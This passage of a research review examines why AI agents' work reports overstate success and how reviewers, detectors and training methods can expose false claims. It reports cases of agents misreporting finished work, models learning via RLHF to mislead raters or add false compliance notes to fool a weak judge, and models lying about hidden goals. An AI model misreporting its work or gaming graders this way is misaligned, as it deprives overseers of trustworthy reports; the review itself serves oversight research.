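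The comparison supports this only weakly. Dautovi and Wu did not originally plan it, and they applied the model and the rule to different kinds of evidence, so agents could really be better at supplying one kind and no better at supplying another. Adjusting for whether a change includes tests also removes part of what the rule measures. Without that adjustment, the rule's gap kept 51% of its original size, and the model's gaps kept 43% to 79%. Dautovi and Wu acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether agents supply more evidence or only present it better. A more direct test would have the same model judge the same pull requests with and without their descriptions.

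The instrument also failed a test its developers had set in advance. Two people labeled 25 pull requests, and the instrument had to match their agreed labels at least 80% of the time on each kind of evidence. It matched 4%, 32% and 60% of the labels on the three kinds labeled by the model, and 44% on the kind labeled by the rule. But the two people hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.154), so these figures don't show how accurate the instrument is. Its errors would inflate the agents' lead by about 20 points if measured against the agreed labels, more than the whole lead it found, but would reduce the lead by 1 point if measured against one rater's original labels.

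Some evidence about the AI judge's reliability doesn't depend on the human labels. When Dautovi and Wu ran the judge three times on 19 pull requests with identical settings, the verdicts differed in 25% of the comparisons between runs. The judge's explanations were also sometimes false. In 77 cases the explanation was that the author had added no test, but 21 of those changes contained a test file. People who rely on an AI judge's account of a review therefore risk being misled, as do people who rely on an agent's account of its work.

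### How training can reward the report

As the second section explained, if graders prefer reports that claim the work was checked, and don't find out whether it was, training can make such claims common on faulty work. Graders, whether people or AI judges, often don't find out because checking the work would take longer than the time they have for each task. They can read a report in a minute, but may need an hour to find a fault in the work. On average, faulty work therefore scores higher with a report that makes it look finished than with an honest one, and the model learns to write reports that make its work look finished.

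Suppose an agent has failed a task, and the grader gives 1 point for work it accepts and none for work it rejects. If the grader notices the fault with probability d, claiming success earns 1 − d points on average. An honest admission that earns h points is the better choice only if

h > 1 − d.

If the grader notices 40% of faults, admitting a fault has to earn more than 0.6 points to score better on average than hiding it. Success would then earn less than 0.4 points more than an admitted failure, so training would push the agent less hard to do the work. A grader that notices 90% of faults could encourage honesty by giving little more than 0.1 points for an admission.

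Yang and colleagues describe two cases in which training rewarded favorable descriptions. A model that simulated the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. An assistant called SALMON began to end its answers with praise for them, and its developers responded by adding a principle against judging its own performance.

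This mechanism matters less when the grader is a set of tests. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers widely regard tests as the most reliable reward for coding tasks, although a wrong solution that passes them still earns the reward, which reinforces the mistake. A reward based only on tests does not depend on the agent's report, so it gives the agent no direct reason to make the report false or accurate.

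More accurate models can still sound surer than they are. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. These findings don't show that graders' preferences caused either problem.

### An early experiment and a failed replication

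*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism on people. Usually in RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well with the reward model. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave 35 people with experience in reading tasks three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

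People approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The false-acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Models made up evidence both before and after training, but people found it more convincing afterward.

The programming task rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. After training, some of its wrong programs passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests. The reviewers had run the code themselves and were still misled, so running a few simple tests may not be enough when a model has learned to pass similar ones.

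In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the reading task. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not assess whether the answer was right. The model being trained received so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they repeated one version with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%.

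In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team explains that it withheld the story on purpose because people short of time can't check a long text for every answer. That is a reasonable model of a hurried reviewer, but it means the result is evidence about graders who can't check the work, not about RLHF in general. The replication suggests that models learn to answer correctly when they and their graders have the material they need.

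The replication also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text alone can't explain the original result. They still consider the general risk plausible, but they think the bugs are serious enough to threaten the original paper's conclusions. They regard its results as weak evidence of whether, or how strongly, standard RLHF encourages models to mislead people.

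### Whether justifications help a reviewer spot errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, developed a measure of whether a model's justification helps a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. They first record whether a rater judges each answer correctly without a justification, and then whether a rater judges it correctly with one. The measure, called balanced verifiability, averages the share of correct judgments with a justification over four groups of answers:

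v_bal = ¼(v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

- FP: wrong answers that the rater accepted without a justification
- TN: wrong answers that the rater rejected without one
- FN: right answers that the rater rejected without one
- TP: right answers that the rater accepted without one

A rater who accepts everything scores 0 in the first two groups and 1 in the other two, so their average is 0.5, the same as guessing, even if the model is right 90% of the time. Separating the groups also means that answers that are easy to judge without help don't dominate the score.

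Only 19 people took part in the human study, all undergraduates judging answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They agreed moderately with AI raters (kappa values of about 0.5). The rest of the study used three inexpensive language models as raters, so its results apply directly to AI reviewers and only tentatively to people.

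Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. Accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points, but balanced verifiability changed little, and on grade-school mathematics it fell after preference training, which teaches a model to favor responses that raters preferred. Tulu's score on wrong answers that raters had first accepted dropped from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

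Among seven models tested on five sets of questions, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores, and again the difference was mainly on wrong answers. Fluency may not be the cause, though. Better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be harder to spot however they are explained. Each set had only 200 questions, so a model that gets 80% right makes only about 40 errors. Comparing justifications of different quality for the same wrong answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

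Changing the style of the justifications didn't reliably help. Making them simpler, more formal or more structured lowered every model's score on grade-school mathematics. Making a model's least confident answers sound uncertain typically raised the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked at least as well. The models' confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were wrong for selective hedging to do better.

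Two repairs did work, and both added information the original justification lacked. For mathematics, a language model compared the response with several other attempts at the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewritten justification marked the claims that model flagged. The table shows the change in balanced verifiability, with the simplified style for comparison.

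| Model | Simplified, school math | Compared with other attempts, school math | Compared with other attempts, competition math | Fact-checked, academic questions | Fact-checked, misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.080 | +0.027 | +0.040 | +0.086 | +0.069 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | −0.059 | +0.048 | +0.024 | +0.066 | +0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.058 | +0.083 | +0.061 | +0.045 | +0.026 |

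Comparing attempts did not reliably help on factual questions, and it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069 on the set designed to mislead. The gains from fact-checking depend on a checker that knows more than the model it checks, and there may be no such checker for the strongest models. Both fixes made the justification more useful by having it report the results of a further check.

### Training models to report honestly

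Developers can't reward a model for stating what it believes, because they usually can't read its beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains how rewarding true statements can produce honesty anyway. In its example, a football referee earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms. The referee's best strategy is to make the call they think is most likely right, which is also the honest one. Using this method for work reports would require a grader who can find out whether each claim is true.

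Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make that easier by asking the model for a second report. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model first answers and then writes a "confession" listing what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This avoids the trade-off in the example above, where rewarding admissions weakened the incentive to succeed.

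Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is also the easier way to earn the confession reward. A grader may struggle to find a fault in a long answer but can quickly confirm one that the model points out. A false confession that fooled the grader half the time would earn less than an honest one that the grader recognized more often than that.

Barak and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weak AI judge and writing tasks that required sentences of particular lengths. The reward encouraged the model to pretend to check its work, and it learned to fool the judge by adding false notes to its answers about its own compliance. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, although the same weak judge graded them. They don't report a run with the same task training and no reward for confessions, which would show how much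 of the improvement came from that reward.

In tests unlike the training tasks, trained models were more likely to admit bad behavior and to count it as a failure. Admissions appeared to decline in one test, on deliberately poor performance. Most of the cases behind that decline were borderline, because the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had given them to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

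Other researchers have trained models to admit misconduct. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The models also became more likely to reveal hidden goals that researchers had instructed them to pursue. Questioning the trained models detected these goals with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, while questioning the original model scored 0 because it lied. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught agents to report their own covert misbehavior, which greatly reduced the share of successful attacks that went undetected.

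These results show that training can reduce a model's tendency to give false reports. But the last two studies mainly concern models that had been told to misbehave and could report what they had done. Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when a model is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose. That could make confessions less useful for everyday work reports, where most of the errors Yang and colleagues classified were overstated success. An agent that concludes a feature works because a few tests passed may not have detected any error to confess.

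## Tests of ways to make reviewers more discerning

However well developers train their agents, some reports will be wrong, and reviewers will have to recognize them. Researchers have tried changing what people see beside an AI's answer, or what they must do before accepting it. Most of these experiments aim to reduce overreliance, but it is easy to do that by making people suspicious of everything, including correct work. Reviewers become more discerning only if d′, the measure of discrimination described in the first section, rises.

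### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

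Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own decision first, which they could then revise. Buçinca and colleagues call these requirements cognitive forcing functions, because they push people to think about each case instead of following a general impression of the AI.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a hurdle, people followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. But people without AI were right 49% of the time, so the hurdles undid less than half the harm from the wrong advice.

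Over all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about as often with a hurdle (57% of the time) as without one (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with a hurdle and 72% without. On that estimate, the hurdles raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5 and made people less willing to accept suggestions. They may therefore have made people somewhat more discerning as well as more cautious. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from separate statistical models.

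The results also combine all three hurdles. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so the experiment doesn't show that committing first works better than a delay. Participants tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more, which could make useful hurdles unpopular. When the AI was wrong, hurdles raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

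Asking reviewers to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's account is not enough by itself. In Khanna and colleagues' study, medical students recorded their own estimates before they saw GPT-4o's advice, but its explanations still drew many of them away from the correct drug. In code review, committing first would mean judging a change before reading the agent's report. A reviewer who missed the fault on that first reading would have little reason to doubt a later report that all tests pass.

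### Disclaimers, highlighted words and unstated answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had randomly made the advice good or bad.

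One group saw plain advice. A second also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A fourth read an argument that led up to the answer without stating it. The table covers the law school questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Its d′ and c values are calculated from the rates.

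| What people saw | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice. People also followed good advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

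The ratio is an imperfect measure of discrimination because it can rise when people merely become more cautious. If readers of plain advice had kept their d′ of 0.26 and become as cautious as readers of highlighted text, the ratio would have risen to about 1.26.

The disclaimer's success is surprising, because the same sentence accompanied all the advice and gave no clue about which advice was bad. It may have prompted people to reread the argument. But the result comes from two questions and did not recur with the jars. It was also the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance almost half the time, though the figure is lower here because the tests overlap. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning they see constantly.

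In the jar task, participants were less discerning when the advice stopped before its final calculation and left them to do the last step. Those who read plain advice moved more than halfway toward it 80% of the time when it was good and 61% when it was bad. Without the final step, both rates were 45%. Participants also spent much longer on this version.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had handled the advice well. On the law school questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.02). A reviewer who feels more confident after reading an AI's account of its checking may therefore have no better reason to accept the work.

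### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone judge an AI's answer only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. To check this, a person would have to solve the maze, which is as much work as they would do without the AI. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

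Most explanations in experiments show what influenced the AI, such as highlighted words in a film review. These words can look sensible even when the AI's verdict is wrong, and odd-looking words may lead the reader to reject a correct verdict. Even a route drawn through a maze can only prove that the maze has a solution. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the AI's argument has failed, but the maze may have another route.

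Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all of those the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced such a gain. The fit is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted results that were already known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

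The maze example resembles one of those experiments, reported by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

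Drawing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than the answer alone, probably because they were so laborious to follow. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

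People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. In the last study, they put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is often a choice about effort rather than an unavoidable bias.

Their results fit the second section's formula for when a check is worth making. A drawn route lowers k, the effort a check takes. A blue line also raises d, the chance of spotting the fault. A larger bonus raises L, the loss from accepting a wrong answer.

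Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly measured how often people accepted wrong answers, which would also fall if people rejected more answers of every kind. But in an unplanned analysis, they found that the drawn route also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, rejecting its answers indiscriminately would have lowered accuracy, so the route probably did make people more discerning. The researchers report no such evidence for the larger bonus.

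The mazes were also an unusually favorable test because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas an agent's false "all tests pass" looks the same as a true one.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped most on hard mazes, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations helped only on easy decisions. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide which of five professions each person had. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its suggestion. When the AI was wrong about an easy biography, people who saw the highlights were less likely to accept its suggestion. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest.

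Difficulty means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes more effort, but it has one clear solution that any patient person can find. Zhang and colleagues called a biography difficult when people working without the AI disagreed about the profession, so reading it longer might not help someone decide. A reader who recognizes a surgeon can see that the AI relied on the wrong words, but a reader torn between a professor and a psychologist has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Both results fit Fok and Weld's argument, because the explanations helped when people could use them to check the answer.

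Code review involves both kinds of difficulty. Checking whether a long change handles every date format correctly may be tedious, but a reviewer can settle it by running examples. Experts may disagree about whether the change suits the project's design, and an agent's explanation can't settle that question in the same way.

The biography experiment included only 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. Its statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between biographies, so a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed only the AI's errors. The highlighted words might have made people reject more correct suggestions too, which would make them more cautious but not more discerning. Even on easy biographies, people accepted the AI's wrong answers more often than people without AI chose those answers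 themselves.

Sources and fact-checked justifications both made errors easier to find, so the earlier results for them also support Fok and Weld. The disclaimer tested by Bo and colleagues is an exception, if its effect is real, because it seemed to improve decisions without making anything easier to verify. Buçinca's hurdles may be another, since they left the explanations unchanged. Making an answer easier to verify helps only if people check it, and a prompt or a pause may sometimes get them to.

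### Retrieved passages and an AI's verdict

In an experiment described earlier, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that an AI's explanation and verdict made people miss errors in another AI's answers. They also measured how much time such help saves. In the experiment, 162 people judged 15 answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

One group could open the whole article, another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's statement about whether the article supported the answer. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes objected to a wrong one. The times in the table are averages for correct judgments, and the acceptance rates, d′ and c are calculated from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance.

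| What people could consult | Time per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| AI's statement | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and all three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers, right or wrong. Using passages took 28% less time than using the whole article.

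These rates imply that reviewers make more correct decisions with the AI's statement than with passages when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then of every 100 answers, reviewers given the statement would reject about 11 fewer right ones but accept 8 more wrong ones. Passages would then be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did at least 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

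Short passages can also leave out something important. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI's statement. The whole-article group also did better than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

All three methods may work less well in everyday use. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the material, but in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, most participants never opened a link.

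### Showing where the AI is uncertain

If reviewers could see which parts of an answer the AI was unsure of, they could check those parts first. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this idea on 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions. The AI answered four correctly, and participants could follow its links or search the web. One group saw no indication of the AI's uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

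| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or changed how long people took, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much the AI's correctness affected whether people agreed with it. The small differences in d′ are therefore weak evidence that any display helped or hurt people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One likely reason the displays showed no clear benefit is that language models often express too much confidence in wrong answers, so the scores gave people little useful information.

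Shading individual words to mark doubt raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, whereas Bo and colleagues found that similar highlighting made people follow advice less. Participants in Bo's study had already committed to an answer, which might explain the difference, but the tasks and displays also differed. Designers therefore can't assume that marking doubtful words will make people more careful.

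People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked less than the group that saw no uncertainty. They clicked links 31.8 times per 100 questions, compared with 55.7, and ran 24.7 web searches, compared with 34.2. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers, so it did not simply reassure them. It seems to have replaced some outside checking without making their decisions more accurate. An agent's detailed account of its tests might have the same effect on a code reviewer, even if it lists what remains uncertain.

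### Checklists and reading order in code review

Code reviewers have their own methods for finding faults, such as using checklists, reading the tests first and splitting up large changes. The trials of these methods measured how well people found faults in ordinary code changes. They did not vary an AI's account of its checking, so they can't show whether a method keeps reviewers from being misled by false claims in that account.

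Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) had professional developers review code in their own way, with a checklist, or with a checklist that guided them through a reviewing strategy. They found no strong relationship between this guidance and how well the developers reviewed. Checklists could reduce mental effort, but reviewers who experienced more mental effort performed better.

Later accounts of checklists conflict. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, concludes that they help in complex reviews and may hurt in simple ones. *Checklists make for better software*, a Horizons magazine article about research at the University of Zurich, reports that they help as long as the task isn't too complex. Given this conflict and the trial's weak result, a team has little reason to expect a checklist to make its reviewers more discerning.

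The evidence for reading tests first is also mixed. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) had 93 developers carry out more than 150 reviews. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), developers who read the tests first found more faults in the tests and the same proportion of faults in the main code. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) adds that the practice did not significantly affect the overall quality or number of comments. Finding faults in tests could still be valuable when an agent writes both the code and the tests.

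Few reviewers seem to go through all the tests before any other files. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined reviews that did not go through files alphabetically. Among those covering both tests and other files, 29% dealt with all the tests first.

A file's position can affect whether reviewers find a fault in it. In an experiment with 106 participants, *First Come First Served* (2022) found that the odds of spotting one of two faults were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. If half of the reviewers would find that fault in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. Putting the riskiest files first could help, but reviewers might then miss more faults in the files moved down the list.

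Splitting a change into smaller parts may more directly help reviewers distinguish faults from correct code. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports a controlled experiment in which reviewers of split changes raised fewer false alarms. This is an improvement if they still find as many real faults.

Other designs have had less testing. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) describes prototypes meant to counter reviewers' biases, including a guide that keeps people from skipping files. Eight people tried them in usability tests, which can show whether a tool is confusing but not whether it helps reviewers catch more faults.

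Reviewers could also read the change before its description, the code review equivalent of committing first. None of the trials above tested this. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed and interviewed expert reviewers and found that they used opportunistic strategies to understand a change, but this can't show which order works best. Reviewers who haven't read the description may not know what the change should do, and so can't tell whether it does it. A team could avoid this problem by having reviewers read the original request first, then the code, and then the agent's account of what it did and checked. A trial of this order would need to include true and false accounts, and sound and faulty code, to show whether reviewers became more discerning or only slower to approve.

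## Checking the claims against records

The designs in the previous section change how reviewers read an AI's account or answer. Reviewers can also use evidence that the reporting agent did not write, such as a log kept by other software, a rerun of the tests, or a new test from someone else. This evidence can still be weak, but the agent can't make it look stronger by choosing better words.

Researchers have studied some of these practices much more thoroughly than others. In the table, "tested" means researchers compared results with and without the practice. "Measured as a tool" means they counted the errors it finds but did not measure its effect on what people accept.

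| Practice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Comparing each claim with the log by hand | Proposed |
| An automatic detector of false claims | Measured as a tool |
| Tests from an independent writer | Measured as a tool |
| Automatic security scans of agents' code | Measured as a tool, by the vendor |
| Telling an agent that an outside check failed | Tested on agents' work, not on human reviewers |
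| Random audits and seeded errors | Proposed as a routine for agents' work |
| Reviewer rotation, audits of approval streaks, named owners | Proposed |

### One report, claim by claim

Yang and colleagues suggest reviewing the claims in a work report as well as the work itself. For each claim, a reviewer can ask what the agent ran, on which version, under which conditions, and whether the result establishes the conclusion. In the case that opens the first section, the agent's "Done" stood for four claims.

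| Claim behind "Done" | What the record contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent merged the changes | A merge commit | Supported |
| The tests pass | 225 passing tests of one part of the project | Supported for that part |
| The agent pushed the work | A successful push to the main repository | True, but the wrong destination |
| The pull request is up to date | A pull request that tracked a branch elsewhere and still had conflicts | False |

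The quickest useful check was to see which commit the pull request pointed to, as the agent itself did when it finally fixed the problem. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the claim the decision depends on, instead of working through the report in order. In another case, an agent reported that a new fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. Anyone who believed this would have thought the main code contained the fix, but quickly comparing the two times would have corrected them.

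Yang and colleagues also want agents to do part of this work by stating the version, the conditions, the supporting record and what remains unchecked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that an agent's own report can never complete a task. The report can only mark the result as ready for checking, and the verdict applies only to the exact version of the work, the checker and the computing environment. Neither source reports testing how its proposal affects reviewers.

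### An automatic detector

Comparing a report with a long log takes time, so Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to do it. The program uses the language model GPT-6 Astra. Its inputs are the complete work report and the relevant record of the session up to that point, including the conversation, commands and outputs. They exclude anything that happened afterward, such as a user's complaint.

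The detector first picks out the checkable claims. It then compares each one with the record, looking for the kinds of error that Yang and colleagues found in real reports, such as overstated success or evidence from the wrong version. Finally, it labels each claim as faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpts and its reasons, so a reviewer can check the label.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the work reports they had labeled by hand. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, and for d′, a claim without an alarm counts as accepted.

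| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 (recall) | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| d′ | 3.1 | 2.0 |

About 21% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of those the detector did not flag. Even so, its 63 misses could leave up to 15% of the reports with an undetected false or unsupported claim.

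The detector's advantage may partly come from how the methods were compared. The researchers did not ask the simpler method for a verdict on every claim, so they counted any claim it did not mention as accepted. The scores also leave out claims that the researchers could not settle, which may be the hardest ones, and the detector may make some of the same mistakes as the people who labeled the claims. It also raises false alarms, for example by requiring separate confirmation of something that a successful command normally does.

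Yang and colleagues did not show the detector's results to reviewers, and no trial has shown that it changes what reviewers accept. Reviewers might use its alarms to find errors, or they might stop reading any report it passes. The researchers also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

An AI can check claims against a record more easily than it can judge whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to each judge whether 2,180 finished pieces of code were correct. Half of the pieces were wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, and the other three, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The wrong code came from agents that had already submitted it as finished, so its faults were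 probably hard to see. But the contrast suggests that an AI reviewer is much more useful when it can compare specific claims with a record.

### Logs, reruns and new tests

A report can accurately describe faulty work, and a log may not contain enough information to settle a claim. Reviewers may then need to rerun a check or write a new one.

| What is wrong with the claim | Does the log expose it? | Does a rerun expose it? | Does a new test expose it? |
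|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the check | Yes | Only if the work fails the check | Only if the work is faulty |
| The check ran on an older version | Yes, if the log names the version | Only if the new version fails | Only if the work is faulty |
| The agent misread or cut the output | Sometimes | Usually | Only if the test covers the same problem |
| The check passed but was too weak | Only to a reader who knows the task | No | Yes, if the test covers the gap |

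The log recorded which version the health check covered, which was enough to show that the "deployed and healthy" report from the first section was false. For the "All clean" report, the surest check would have been to rerun the scanner and read its full output.

Neither method would have been enough to expose the error in another of Yang and colleagues' cases. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested only 100 results, which overrode the new default. Checking the default again would have confirmed the edit without revealing the problem. Somebody had to run a search from the page when there were more than 100 findings to return.

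A new test can be simple. One agent added instructions to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. The program discarded every instruction because each began with a comment. The user discovered the problem by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

Rerunning tests is also of little use if they never execute the new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 1,664 merged Python pull requests from coding agents. In 64.8% of them, the project's existing tests executed none of the changed lines. For those pull requests, a true report that "all existing tests pass" would be almost no evidence about the new code. Coverage was better in 213 Java pull requests, where existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines. Reviewers can use standard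 coverage tools to see which lines the tests execute, though those lines can still be wrong.

### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that tests stop being independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. If an agent misunderstands a request, it can write the same misunderstanding into both. The user therefore has to check both the code and whether the tests capture what they wanted.

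*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect with five language models. The researchers collected faulty programs that the models had written for standard programming tasks, then asked the models for tests, either in the same conversation after the faulty program or in a fresh conversation with only the task description. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone caught about 25%.

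The tests written after the code were not generally fewer and executed about as many lines, so the likely problem is that their expected results were wrong. When models were given the code, also giving them the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points, apparently because they relied so heavily on the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that when models were given faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

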